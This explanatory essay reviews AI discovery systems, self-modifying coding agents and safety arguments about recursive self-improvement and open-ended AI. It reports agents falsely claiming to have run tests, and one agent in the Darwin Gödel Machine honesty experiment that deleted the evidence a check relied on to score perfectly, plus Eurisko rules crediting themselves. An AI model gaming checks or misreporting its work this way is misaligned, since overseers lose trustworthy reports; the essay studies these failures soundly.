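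A dispute from the previous month shows that even collected data and experience can be hard to tell apart. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the proof shows that a fluid's motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's October statement links to this page where it mentions its "internal frontier model".

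Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for almost a year and had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his account, in which OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but OpenAI never answered his question about training. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped improve its models. The article also says that no evidence proves their private work trained the model behind the proof.

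Whatever happened in that case, sessions like these could be valuable as training data. They record how experts work through an unsolved problem, including their false starts, and Hughes and colleagues said people seldom write this process down. Every company whose models help with research now accumulates such records, which weakens the argument that a dataset can't show how discovery works.

### Two readings of the results

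On one reading, the October results count against the practical claim. OpenAI describes no learning from one problem to the next, so the model's weights probably stayed fixed while it worked. It still found hundreds of things that no person had known. It didn't need to run experiments or build an archive over months, and most of the time one prompt was enough. The results contradict any interpretation of the 2024 argument in which a finished model can only repeat its training data.

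On the other reading, the results show an excellent problem solver inside an open-ended process run by people. Mathematicians had formulated the problems, often decades earlier, and OpenAI selected them. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, the effort that led to the Navier–Stokes proof began when staff heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The staff then decided to try the model on all those still open. Hughes and colleagues' exception for models with an outside check also fits mathematics well, since a proof is either valid or not.

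A single batch of results can't show whether the model would keep producing novel work, though there are some signs that these results build on one another. The proof about equations with fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and four other papers cite the one about the zeta function. OpenAI published few of the prompts, so outsiders mostly can't tell whether an agent found such connections itself or was given the earlier results in its instructions. A better test would be to let the model choose its own problems, give it its earlier results to build on, and check after some months whether mathematicians were still learning from its work.

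How much mathematicians can learn from the manuscripts is also uncertain. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of results could do many new things with them. But they have to understand the ideas first, and 722 manuscripts arrived at once. Aaronson took this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the results as well. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI-produced results. Without such work, the manuscripts could be new to mathematicians but never become learnable for them.

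### Research without a quick check

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check an attempt. Cao and Yang observe that AI-assisted discovery has advanced fastest where checking is easy, formal and automatic, as in coding, theorem proving and algorithm design. In these areas, a system can try many candidates and build on the ones that pass. Checking is slower in other fields. Testing a biological hypothesis may take months of experiments, and a new material has to go through stress tests and larger-scale production before anyone knows its value.

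Cao and Yang also cite analyses finding that research ideas generated by language models, unlike those of human researchers, cover a narrow range and mostly combine existing ideas. Those analyses predate the October results, so they can't show whether this is also true of the model behind those results.

Even a long list of theorems is therefore weak evidence about discovery in general. A wrong proof fails at a definite step, but a new training method may need an expensive run before anyone knows whether it helps, and a research paper can be technically sound without addressing the question that matters.

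### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang see slow checking as only part of the problem. They also argue that current AI mostly searches within a frame that people supply: the available concepts, the permitted kinds of answer and the standard of success. They describe two gaps between such a system and one that could change the frame. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing new concepts that are worth keeping. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a new concept before anyone knows what it will be good for.

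They define a useful new concept by what it saves. Suppose a programmer's ten tasks each need a program of 100 symbols. A new function costs 60 symbols to define and shortens each program to 70. The total falls from 1,000 symbols to 60 + 700 = 760, so the function has paid for itself. With only one task, the total would have risen from 100 to 130. In general, a new concept π passes this test on a family of tasks *F* if

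*L*(π) + Σ *L*′(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*)

where *L*(π) is the length of the concept's own description, *L*(*f*) is the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that the system can find with a given amount of searching, and *L*′(*f*) is the same length once the concept is available. Both sums run over all the tasks in *F*.

Cao and Yang also require the concept to let the system solve a task it couldn't solve before. Suppose an eleventh task needs a program of 180 symbols, and the search can only find programs of up to 150. If the function shortens the program to 140, the system can solve the task.

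As written, the two requirements interfere with each other. Cao and Yang treat a solution's length as infinite if the search can't find it. If the search couldn't solve one of the tasks beforehand, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite, and any concept that makes all the tasks solvable passes, however long its description. If any task remains unsolvable with the new concept, both sides are infinite and the concept fails, however much it shortens the other solutions. Applying the inequality only to tasks that were solvable from the start would probably fix this and keep the idea intact.

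To illustrate the vocabulary gap, Cao and Yang imagine a model that has never learned any mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number by itself and use it again later, and say that no current system does this. DreamCoder is a modest real example, although people choose its tasks and its test. It writes small programs, turns recurring fragments into reusable functions, and uses them to solve later tasks.

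The verifier gap has an easier and a harder form. In the easier form, people know what success would look like but may have to wait years to measure it, as in a drug trial. Cao and Yang suggest using quick estimates in the meantime, such as how much a hypothesis shortens the description of the data, and correcting them when real outcomes arrive. The harder form arises with concepts such as entropy. A fixed test could not have scored entropy, because much of its value came from theories and technologies that nobody could have described without it.

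They sort existing systems into four levels:

| Level | What the system can change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Its answer, with no loop of testing and improvement | Ordinary chatbots |
| L1 | A series of candidates, scored by a fixed test | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | Some of its building blocks or research plans as well, with tasks and tests that people supply | DreamCoder, AI systems that propose and test hypotheses |
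| L3 | Its concepts and its standard of success as well | None |

By these criteria, OpenAI's mathematics model would probably belong at L0 or L1, depending on whether it could check its proofs while it worked. The levels don't measure how hard a problem is, and a system at a low level can evidently solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This makes it easier to imagine a fixed system that beats everyone at today's tasks.

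The October results also give some reason to doubt the view Cao and Yang published in July. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like recombination. But the paper also proves a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers such as primes by ruling out the others. If the sieve shortens many later proofs or makes new ones possible, it will count as a useful new concept under Cao and Yang's test, even though a model produced it without any special mechanism for inventing concepts.

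The levels also don't match the 2024 definition. Hughes and colleagues think AlphaGo meets that definition, but Cao and Yang's criteria would put it near the bottom because the rules of Go and the meaning of winning never changed. Cao and Yang say they are asking which internal operation produces novelty, while Hughes and colleagues ask only whether an observer keeps finding it.

An observer's impression can mislead, as it did with Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, an early discovery program. It altered small programs at random, kept those that its built-in rules of thumb rated as interesting, and seemed to invent one mathematical concept after another. Lenat later concluded that much of this came from the programming language, in which random changes often corresponded to meaningful mathematics. His next program, Eurisko, could also revise its rules for judging what was worth pursuing,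 and some of the rules survived by assigning themselves credit for successes they hadn't produced.

Eurisko had started to close the verifier gap, but it failed because its search could then exploit the standard of success. Newer agents that edit their own code mostly avoid this problem because the test is outside their control. Only one of the three that Cao and Yang discuss changes its test as it runs.

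## Agents that rewrite themselves, 2025 to 2026

A self-modifying agent edits its own code, prompts, tools or memory and keeps the changes. If the edits make it a better programmer, they may also make it better at editing itself, so each improvement could help produce the next. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

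### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an idealized program of this kind, the Gödel machine. As Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, the machine rewrites its own code whenever it can prove mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, the amount of success it can expect on average. If *p* is the present program, *p*′ a possible replacement and *U* the utility, a simplified version of the rule is

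replace *p* with *p*′ only after proving that E[*U*(*p*′)] > E[*U*(*p*)]

The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to build formal statements about themselves.

Such proofs are possible for some narrow changes, such as replacing one sorting routine with another that gives the same output in fewer steps. But nobody can prove that a coding agent will fix more bugs if it gets a new tool for running tests, because that depends on how a particular language model uses the tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that the original requirement for proof is unworkable in practice. The system it describes makes a change first and then tests whether it helped. Schmidhuber had tried a related method in the 1990s, which undid a program's changes to itself unless they led to faster reward.

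Testing makes the system possible to build, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a proof would, because it covers only the tasks in the test and not every situation that the proof's assumptions describe.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, which supplies instructions and tools and decides what happens in which order. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits only this surrounding program, often called a scaffold. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each cycle then has five steps:

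1. Pick a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working children have the best chance.
2. Propose a change. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed, and describes one general improvement as a request to a software engineer.
3. Edit. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
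5. Keep or discard. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One that solves only a fifth of the tasks but has no children gets about 0.047, so the search is almost as likely to try it.

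Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on the part of Polyglot used in the search. On all of Polyglot, it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Part of the apparent gain on the smaller set was therefore probably luck, because a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky agent.

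The edits were ones a competent engineer might suggest. Agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. Two of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score at first, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

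The best agents did about as well as the leading open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, and far better than Aider, a human-designed agent, on Polyglot. They still trailed the best closed commercial systems. The experiment used language models from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparisons within it are now more informative than the scores.

### What the archive and the self-editing added

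Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, tasks used in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive kept, but always edit the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

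Removing the archive did the most damage. The search could no longer return to an earlier agent, so a single bad edit handicapped every later one.

Self-modification helped less. When the starting agent made all the edits, the system still achieved about 60 per cent of the full gain on both benchmarks through an ordinary search for better programs. Only the remaining 40 per cent or so could have come from agents becoming better editors, which is what matters for recursive self-improvement.

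One more direct sign that they did is that 51.3 per cent of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent when the starting agent made every edit. The figure was also 32.5 per cent in the version without an archive, where the agents did edit themselves, so self-modification alone doesn't explain the difference.

Some of the full system's advantage over the versions without the archive or without self-modification may come from extra computation. One run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, while a run of either reduced version cost about $10,000. The full system's Polyglot result is repeatable, since three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

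The edits also had to be useful beyond the tests used to select them. The model that proposed changes had access to the hidden tests for each failed task, so it might have written answers into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which is good evidence that some of its improvements were general.

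Results with other language models were less consistent. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of tasks with the starting program and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. On Polyglot, the evolved program improved two other models by just over one percentage point each. Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but the Polyglot figures hardly support this.

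The agents couldn't change the language model's weights, the rule for choosing parents or the way the archive worked, and the benchmark stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could retrain its own model, or evolve the tasks along with the agents, as POET did with its obstacle courses. They acknowledge that "true open-ended processes" aren't tied to a single objective. Their system explores in an open-ended way but still has a fixed measure of success.

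### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues worried that edits chosen only for benchmark scores might introduce security flaws or unwanted behaviour, and that later generations might amplify them. Repeated edits could also make the code too complicated for people to follow. The researchers therefore ran every agent with time limits and restricted network access in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. They kept a record of every edit and did not use the evolved agents for real work. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour.

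The researchers did find cheating when they tried to use the system to make agents more honest. The agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as software tests, when they had not. The researchers replaced the coding score with a score from 0 to 2 for avoiding such false claims. An automatic check measured this score on three tasks, and the researchers ran the system for 150 cycles.

One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the false claims. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits without solving the problem. Against its instructions, it had removed information that the check needed to detect false claims. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they say that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the code.

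The agent that cheated had the higher score of the two. It couldn't access the check, but it could edit the code that produced the check's evidence. This shows that protecting a test isn't enough if the agent produces the records the test uses. That lesson is more specific than the earlier one from GenProg, whose candidate program deleted the correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiments were safe throughout, but say that scaled-up versions could be unsafe. One safeguard they suggest is a component that no agent can modify, which would evaluate the rest of the system and stop it if necessary. To catch a case like this one, that component would also have to collect its own evidence.

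### Judging by descendants, and editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parent agents mainly by their own scores, which may poorly predict how well their descendants will perform. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

In an invented example, agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks, and its three children solve 38, 40 and 42 per cent. Agent B solves only 35 per cent, but its three children solve 48, 52 and 56 per cent. Under the earlier rule, A has a weight of 0.125 and B about 0.046, so A is nearly three times as likely to become a parent again. A rule based on the children's average score would favour B, whose children average 52 per cent against 40 for A's. B may have acquired a feature, such as clearer records of failed attempts, that makes later edits easier but does little for its own score. The drawback is that this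 evidence exists only once an agent has descendants, and each one costs money to produce and test.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the fixed steps that lead to an edit, including how a model reads the record of a failure and phrases a request. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, makes these steps editable too, according to Yu and colleagues, whose optimizer-designing agents build on it. They report that the approach led to improvements in more than one field.

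Letting an agent change how it edits itself is especially useful outside programming. An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at editing itself, but one that gets better at marking essays has no such advantage, so its self-editing procedure has to improve separately.

Yu and colleagues call systems like Hyperagents "fully open-ended", but better scores in several fields don't establish that, at least under the 2024 definition. In their own system, the agent whose main job was to rewrite instructions also had permission to change the optimizer project, though it rarely did.

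### The AI Scientist and automated AI research

Agents that rewrite their scaffolds improve a small part of an AI system. Some developers are also trying to automate the research that produces better training methods and new model designs. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses and plots the results, writes a paper and reviews it. The company developed it from 2024 onwards and published an account of it in Nature in March 2026.

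One of the system's manuscripts passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. This shows that the system can take a project from an idea to an acceptable paper, but it is weak evidence of important discoveries because the workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions.

The AI Scientist doesn't rewrite itself the way the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but Sakana AI wants it to build better models, which would then power a better AI Scientist.

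Recursive, the start-up that Clune and Rocktäschel co-founded, has published results that are easier to judge. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. It runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. The company reports three records:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
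|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one chip (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 short programs for graphics chips (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures how many bits a model needs, on average, to encode each byte of unseen text. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents set the previous record on the first task. Recursive removed some minor cheats from the record-holding solution and tested it ten times before making the comparison, which is more careful than quoting the old figure.

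In another test on the same task, the system began with a deliberately basic program and improved it from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the community's record. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying models may have learned many of the public techniques in training, so the result doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them.

The company chose these tasks partly because they have clear scores and give quick feedback, so they are a poor guide to research that takes longer to check. The gains on the first task came from combining many changes rather than from one new idea, although much human progress in machine learning happens the same way.

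Richard Socher, another of Recursive's founders, sets a stricter standard for recursive self-improvement. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, he says that using AI to improve some other system is "just improvement". In the recursive kind, the AI would work on itself and automate the whole process of having research ideas, implementing them and checking them. On the three benchmarks, Recursive's system improved small models and chip programs rather than itself.

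### Two organisations and their safety commitments

In June 2026 Sakana AI, which had worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Clune's group at the University of British Columbia, set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo. The company wants to use AI to redesign AI development, and eventually to have agents write, test and check the code of the models they run on. It wants to do this with modest computing power, so that countries without the largest data centres can take part. As evidence that this is feasible, it cites ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs and needed only 150 trial solutions for some hard optimization problems.

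Sakana AI is unusually frank about what goes wrong. It says it has seen searches drift away from the conditions they were meant for, changes pass benchmarks but fail in use, and agents find ways around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement and promises to publish openly. But openness and low cost make a technique easier to copy, so if the lab succeeds, many more organisations will be able to run such systems, including some that take less care.

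Recursive's stated aim on its home page is "recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". It plans to start with AI research and then move on to every other science. AWS will supply the computing infrastructure under a deal announced in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS*. Recursive promises to make safety a priority throughout and to ensure that the system helps humanity flourish.

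Clune adds in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that the company will expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. Neither statement includes a test that a system must pass or a result that would make the company stop. Without such a condition, outsiders can't easily tell whether Recursive is keeping its promise.

One of Clune's three reasons for building the technology is that superintelligence could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Another is that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so people who care about safety should take part. He made a similar argument in 2019, when he proposed AI-generating algorithms.

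His third reason is that open-ended methods can make AI safer. He points to Rainbow Teaming and similar systems, which automatically search for surprising abilities and weaknesses in AI models so that developers can fix them. The experiment on false claims gives this argument mixed support, because the same search produced a real improvement and a fake one that scored higher.

### Objections from outside

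By September 2026 the largest AI companies were also discussing recursive self-improvement. The Associated Press, in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), reported that companies use the term differently. Some use it for any feedback from AI that helps to improve a model, while others use it only when the AI does the work without people. Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

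Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, objects mainly to the speed. AI works much faster than people, so research accelerates as AI takes over more of it. He told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". In November the institute published a statement against Anthropic, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

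John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is more sceptical about a runaway process. He says a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. He thinks experiments in which AI models train and improve other AI systems have brought small gains but no great creative leaps.

The Darwin Gödel Machine fits Thickstun's description better than Aguirre's. It made useful but unsurprising edits to the code around a fixed language model, and the experiment didn't show progress speeding up. But this result can't settle their disagreement, because the companies Aguirre worries about are using AI to improve the models themselves, which the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't do.

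The companies' statements also weaken Clune's claim that self-improving AI is inevitable. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, says rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic choices. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, rejects AI with unlimited autonomy. Elon Musk, by contrast, expects xAI to fully automate the process no later than 2027.

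A company that would prefer to wait may still go ahead if it expects a rival to do so. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats the decision to start as a game between two parties facing the same choice. Conitzer also argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. If he is right, Clune has little basis for his confidence that the benefits will outweigh the risks.

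## The argument that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design

Conitzer complains that researchers have no clear framework for judging where self-improving AI will lead. The 2024 definition offers a starting point for one, since it concerns what an observer can predict. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) use that definition to argue that nobody can certify an open-ended system as safe once and then leave it running. They posted the first version in February 2025, and ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted a revised version for 2026 under the title *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. It is a position paper and reports no experiments.

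### Why one approval may not last

Take a system that produces scientific discoveries, which might include the recipe for a dangerous new virus. A regulator studies its first *t* artifacts and has to decide whether it may keep running. Write *P*ₜ(*A*) for the probability that the regulator, knowing only those *t* artifacts, would give to a later artifact *A*. Sheth and colleagues derive from the novelty condition that

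for every *t* and every later time *s*, there is a still later time *u* such that E[*P*ₜ(*A*ᵤ)] < E[*P*ₜ(*A*ₛ)]

However far ahead the regulator looks, some artifact further on will seem even less likely from today's position.

The condition for a failed certificate has the same form, with risk in place of probability. If *R*ₜ(*A*) is the risk of an artifact as the regulator can judge it at time *t*, then in simplified notation an approval given at *t* fails to cover the future if

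*R*ₜ(*A*ᵤ) > *R*ₜ(*A*ₛ) for some *u* later than *s*

The regulator may have accepted the risk of everything expected up to time *s*, but something riskier comes afterwards. Both risks are assessed using the same judgement, fixed at time *t*.

Sheth and colleagues also define safety in a way that suits this argument, as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, even when the artifacts are new. Engineers often call a system unsafe when it departs from its intended behaviour, but the paper doesn't use that definition because nobody can list in advance what an open-ended system is supposed to produce. Under the paper's definition, a system that nobody can assess is less safe even if it has done no harm.

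They describe seven risks, which have five main causes:

| Cause | Risks | How the trouble arises |
|---|---|---|
| A constant supply of new things | Unpredictability; harm to society | People can't foresee the artifacts, and institutions may adapt to them too slowly |
| No stated objective | Weak control; misalignment | Designers can only shape the search and hope it leads to what they value |
| Changes that build on one another | Poor traceability | A small early difference can alter everything later, so a run is hard to repeat or explain |
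| Long runs with uncertain returns | High costs | The system uses computing power and reviewers' time before anyone knows whether it will be useful |
| Competing aims | A trade-off between speed, novelty and safety | Improving two of these tends to worsen the third |

Misalignment has other causes too. A system's goals may change during a run, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Agents that don't want to hurt anyone can also end up in a situation where each has to harm the others to get by.

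### A frozen observer and one who keeps watching

The first step of the derivation needs a small correction. Sheth and colleagues assume that a higher loss means a lower probability. This is true of a single prediction under the usual loss for probabilities, the negative logarithm, but it can be false for averages. For example, an artifact that always gets a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. An artifact that gets 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half has a higher average loss, about 1.24 bits, but also a higher average probability, 0.55. The argument still holds if it compares average log probabilities instead.

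A larger problem is that novelty doesn't determine how fast an old judgement gets worse. In two invented systems, an observer who has seen *t* artifacts predicts artifact *T*. The expected error is 2 − (½)^(*T*−*t*) in system A and *T*² − *t*² in system B. Both errors rise with *T* and fall with *t*, so both systems are novel and learnable. But for a fixed *t*, the error stays below 2 in A and grows without limit in B.

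| Observer | Error for system A | Error for system B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after artifact 10, predicts artifact 11 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Stopped after artifact 10, predicts artifact 100 | just under 2 | 9,900 |
| Watched up to artifact 99, predicts artifact 100 | 1.5 | 199 |

An approval of system A loses little value over time because the error never reaches 2, whereas an approval of system B soon becomes worthless. Both systems meet the definition, so a regulator can't use it to decide how long a certificate should last.

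In both systems, the observer who kept watching predicts artifact 100 better than the one who stopped. This follows from learnability, which Sheth and colleagues include in their definition of open-ended AI. Their argument is therefore much stronger against one-time approval than against continuous oversight, which they themselves recommend.

But learnability doesn't guarantee that continuous oversight is good enough. It compares two predictions of the same artifact, so a system can be learnable even if each new artifact is no easier to predict than the last. In system B, the error in predicting the next artifact grows from 21 to 199 even for someone who watches continuously. The random walk that meets the 2024 definition is a milder case, since watching it never makes the next step easier to predict.

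Learnability also doesn't account for how long the observer needs to study each artifact, and some artifacts cause harm as soon as they exist. Seeing the virus recipe would help the regulator predict later recipes, but it wouldn't undo the harm if somebody had already used that one.

### Surprising artifacts and harmful ones

The formula for a failed certificate requires a riskier artifact, but novelty only makes an artifact less predictable. POET's obstacle courses kept surprising its designers, yet they could not have hurt anybody because they were simulated terrain. An artifact can also be dangerous while being entirely predictable, as a land mine is.

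Whether the gap matters depends on the loss the observer chooses. A regulator could choose one that measures only whether an artifact is dangerous. A system that designs chairs might then keep surprising a furniture critic without ever surprising the regulator.

The argument for misalignment also needs premises beyond novelty and learnability, such as designers misjudging where their incentives will lead or goals drifting during the run. The argument about risk needs a premise about where the search can go. If the system can reach dangerous artifacts and nothing steers it away from them, a longer run has more chances to find one. That is plausible for a system that designs viruses, or one that writes software and has internet access.

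### How predictable is training with a fixed reward?

Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, so someone who knows the reward function can partly predict what the agent will do.

The designers of a system with a fixed objective know which number will go up, but not necessarily how. Karl Sims knew exactly what he was rewarding and still didn't expect tall towers that fell over. Sheth and colleagues themselves list specification gaming and reward hacking, two names for earning a high score in an unintended way, as typical failures of systems with fixed objectives. To predict such behaviour from a reward, a person would first have to think of all the ways to earn it. Sheth and colleagues claim only "partial predictability" for these systems, which is more defensible but makes the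 contrast with open-ended systems smaller.

The contrast also doesn't match the definition they use. Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo as open-ended, even though it had a very clear reward. Professionals couldn't predict its moves, but everyone knew it would only place stones on a board. Its reward had little to do with that. AlphaGo was harmless because it could affect only a narrow range of things, and the same limit would make many systems without a reward harmless too.

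A fixed reward still has the clear advantage that people can change it when something goes wrong, as Sims did. The designer of an open-ended search may be able to adjust only indirect incentives.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues call their trade-off an "impossible triangle". They argue that a system can't have high speed, novelty and safety all at once, so people must limit one to suit the application. They would accept slower and less adventurous search in drug discovery, less safety in games and art, and less novelty in self-driving cars, which need quick and reliable responses.

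These are sensible priorities, but they don't show that the triangle is impossible, and Sheth and colleagues offer neither a proof nor a measurement. They also change what they mean by safety. In the trade-off they use it to mean keeping to predefined constraints, although they had earlier rejected definitions that depend on specifying errors in advance.

A weaker version of the claim has a better argument behind it. Suppose a team has 80 hours of expert time a day for checking. If a routine artifact takes half an hour, the team can check 160 a day. If a very unfamiliar one takes eight hours, it can check ten. A developer who wants more than ten artifacts a day must then skip some checks or accept less novelty. This trade-off is real, but it depends on how long checking takes, and checking can get faster. For example, a computer can check that a formal proof is correct whether or not its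 ideas are familiar, though that check doesn't cover whether publishing the proof is wise.

Some results from robotics also suggest that safety can be achieved with only a moderate loss of performance. For instance, the safe version of MAP-Elites kept a simulated pendulum out of the unsafe zone almost all the time and lost only part of its reward. But the task was simple and people could mark the danger beforehand, so the result may not hold for a system that invents things nobody has thought of.

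Sheth and colleagues also consider the view that safety work can wait, because current open-ended systems are too weak to do serious harm and tight constraints would slow them down. This is reasonable for a simulated walker but less so for an agent that edits its own code, and oversight methods take time to develop. They also mention the view that open-ended systems are inherently uncontrollable, which would make safety measures futile. If so, that is a stronger reason not to build them than to build them without safeguards.

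### The safety section of the 2024 paper

People who want open-ended AI had already conceded much of this. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues devoted a section of their paper to safety and called solutions to the problems it described "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. They organised the section around how knowledge passes between people and AI.

They begin with the risks of what the AI creates. A discovery may have both peaceful and harmful uses, and the danger grows if the system can act on it immediately. They describe open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration and hope that methods for safe exploration in reinforcement learning will help.

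People must then guide the system, but Hughes and colleagues concede that such systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". An open-ended system often has no well-defined objective that people could edit, as they can with an ordinary agent. Even if people could direct the system, they would need to know when to do so, so it would have to alert them to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. Hughes and colleagues say that steering a system effectively without destroying its open-endedness is an open problem. They add that the problem also affects usefulness, because a system free to explore all of mathematics might spend its effort on obscure theorems.

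Society has to adapt too. Governments that act early know little about a new technology, but if they wait, it may be too entrenched to change. Hughes and colleagues want decision-makers to be ready to revise rules quickly as artifacts appear. They also warn that two systems may each work well alone but interfere with each other, so that both stop producing anything new and people lose the means to respond to new problems.

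Since nobody can foresee every such failure, they propose that safety should be "anti-fragile", meaning the joint system of people and AI gets stronger by dealing with failures as they happen. Aviation has improved in roughly this way, by investigating crashes. But this worked because each crash left the investigators and the rest of the industry in place. The approach can't deal with a first failure too large to recover from.

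Clune acknowledges that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they can surprise people, but he wants to use the same quality to find weaknesses in AI models. However, Hughes and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that novelty and learnability don't guarantee coverage, which is why an open-ended system can become superhuman at Go and still lose to a simple strategy. A search for weaknesses could likewise keep finding new ones for months and still miss the most important one.

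### When people can no longer follow

Hughes and colleagues claim that as artifacts become more complex, people may become unable to learn from them and so to give informed guidance. The system would then be unsafe, and it would also no longer be open-ended for human observers, because it would not be learnable to them. Interpretability and open-endedness would therefore be parts of the same goal.

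This is correct as a statement about the definition, but it provides no protection by itself, because a system doesn't stop when it no longer meets the definition. If engineers can follow a machine's designs in March but not in April, the machine will still keep producing them.

Developers could turn this claim into a safety requirement by regularly testing whether specialists predict new artifacts better after studying earlier ones, and pausing the system when the improvement disappears. Hughes and colleagues come close to this when they recommend designing systems partly to teach their observers, but they do not set a threshold or say who would stop the system.

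They hope that usefulness will push developers in the same direction, since a discovery is hard to use if no one understands it. This is often true of theorems. But a company can sell a battery that lasts twice as long without anyone knowing why, so developers have the least incentive to understand a discovery when the product is easy to test and hard to explain.

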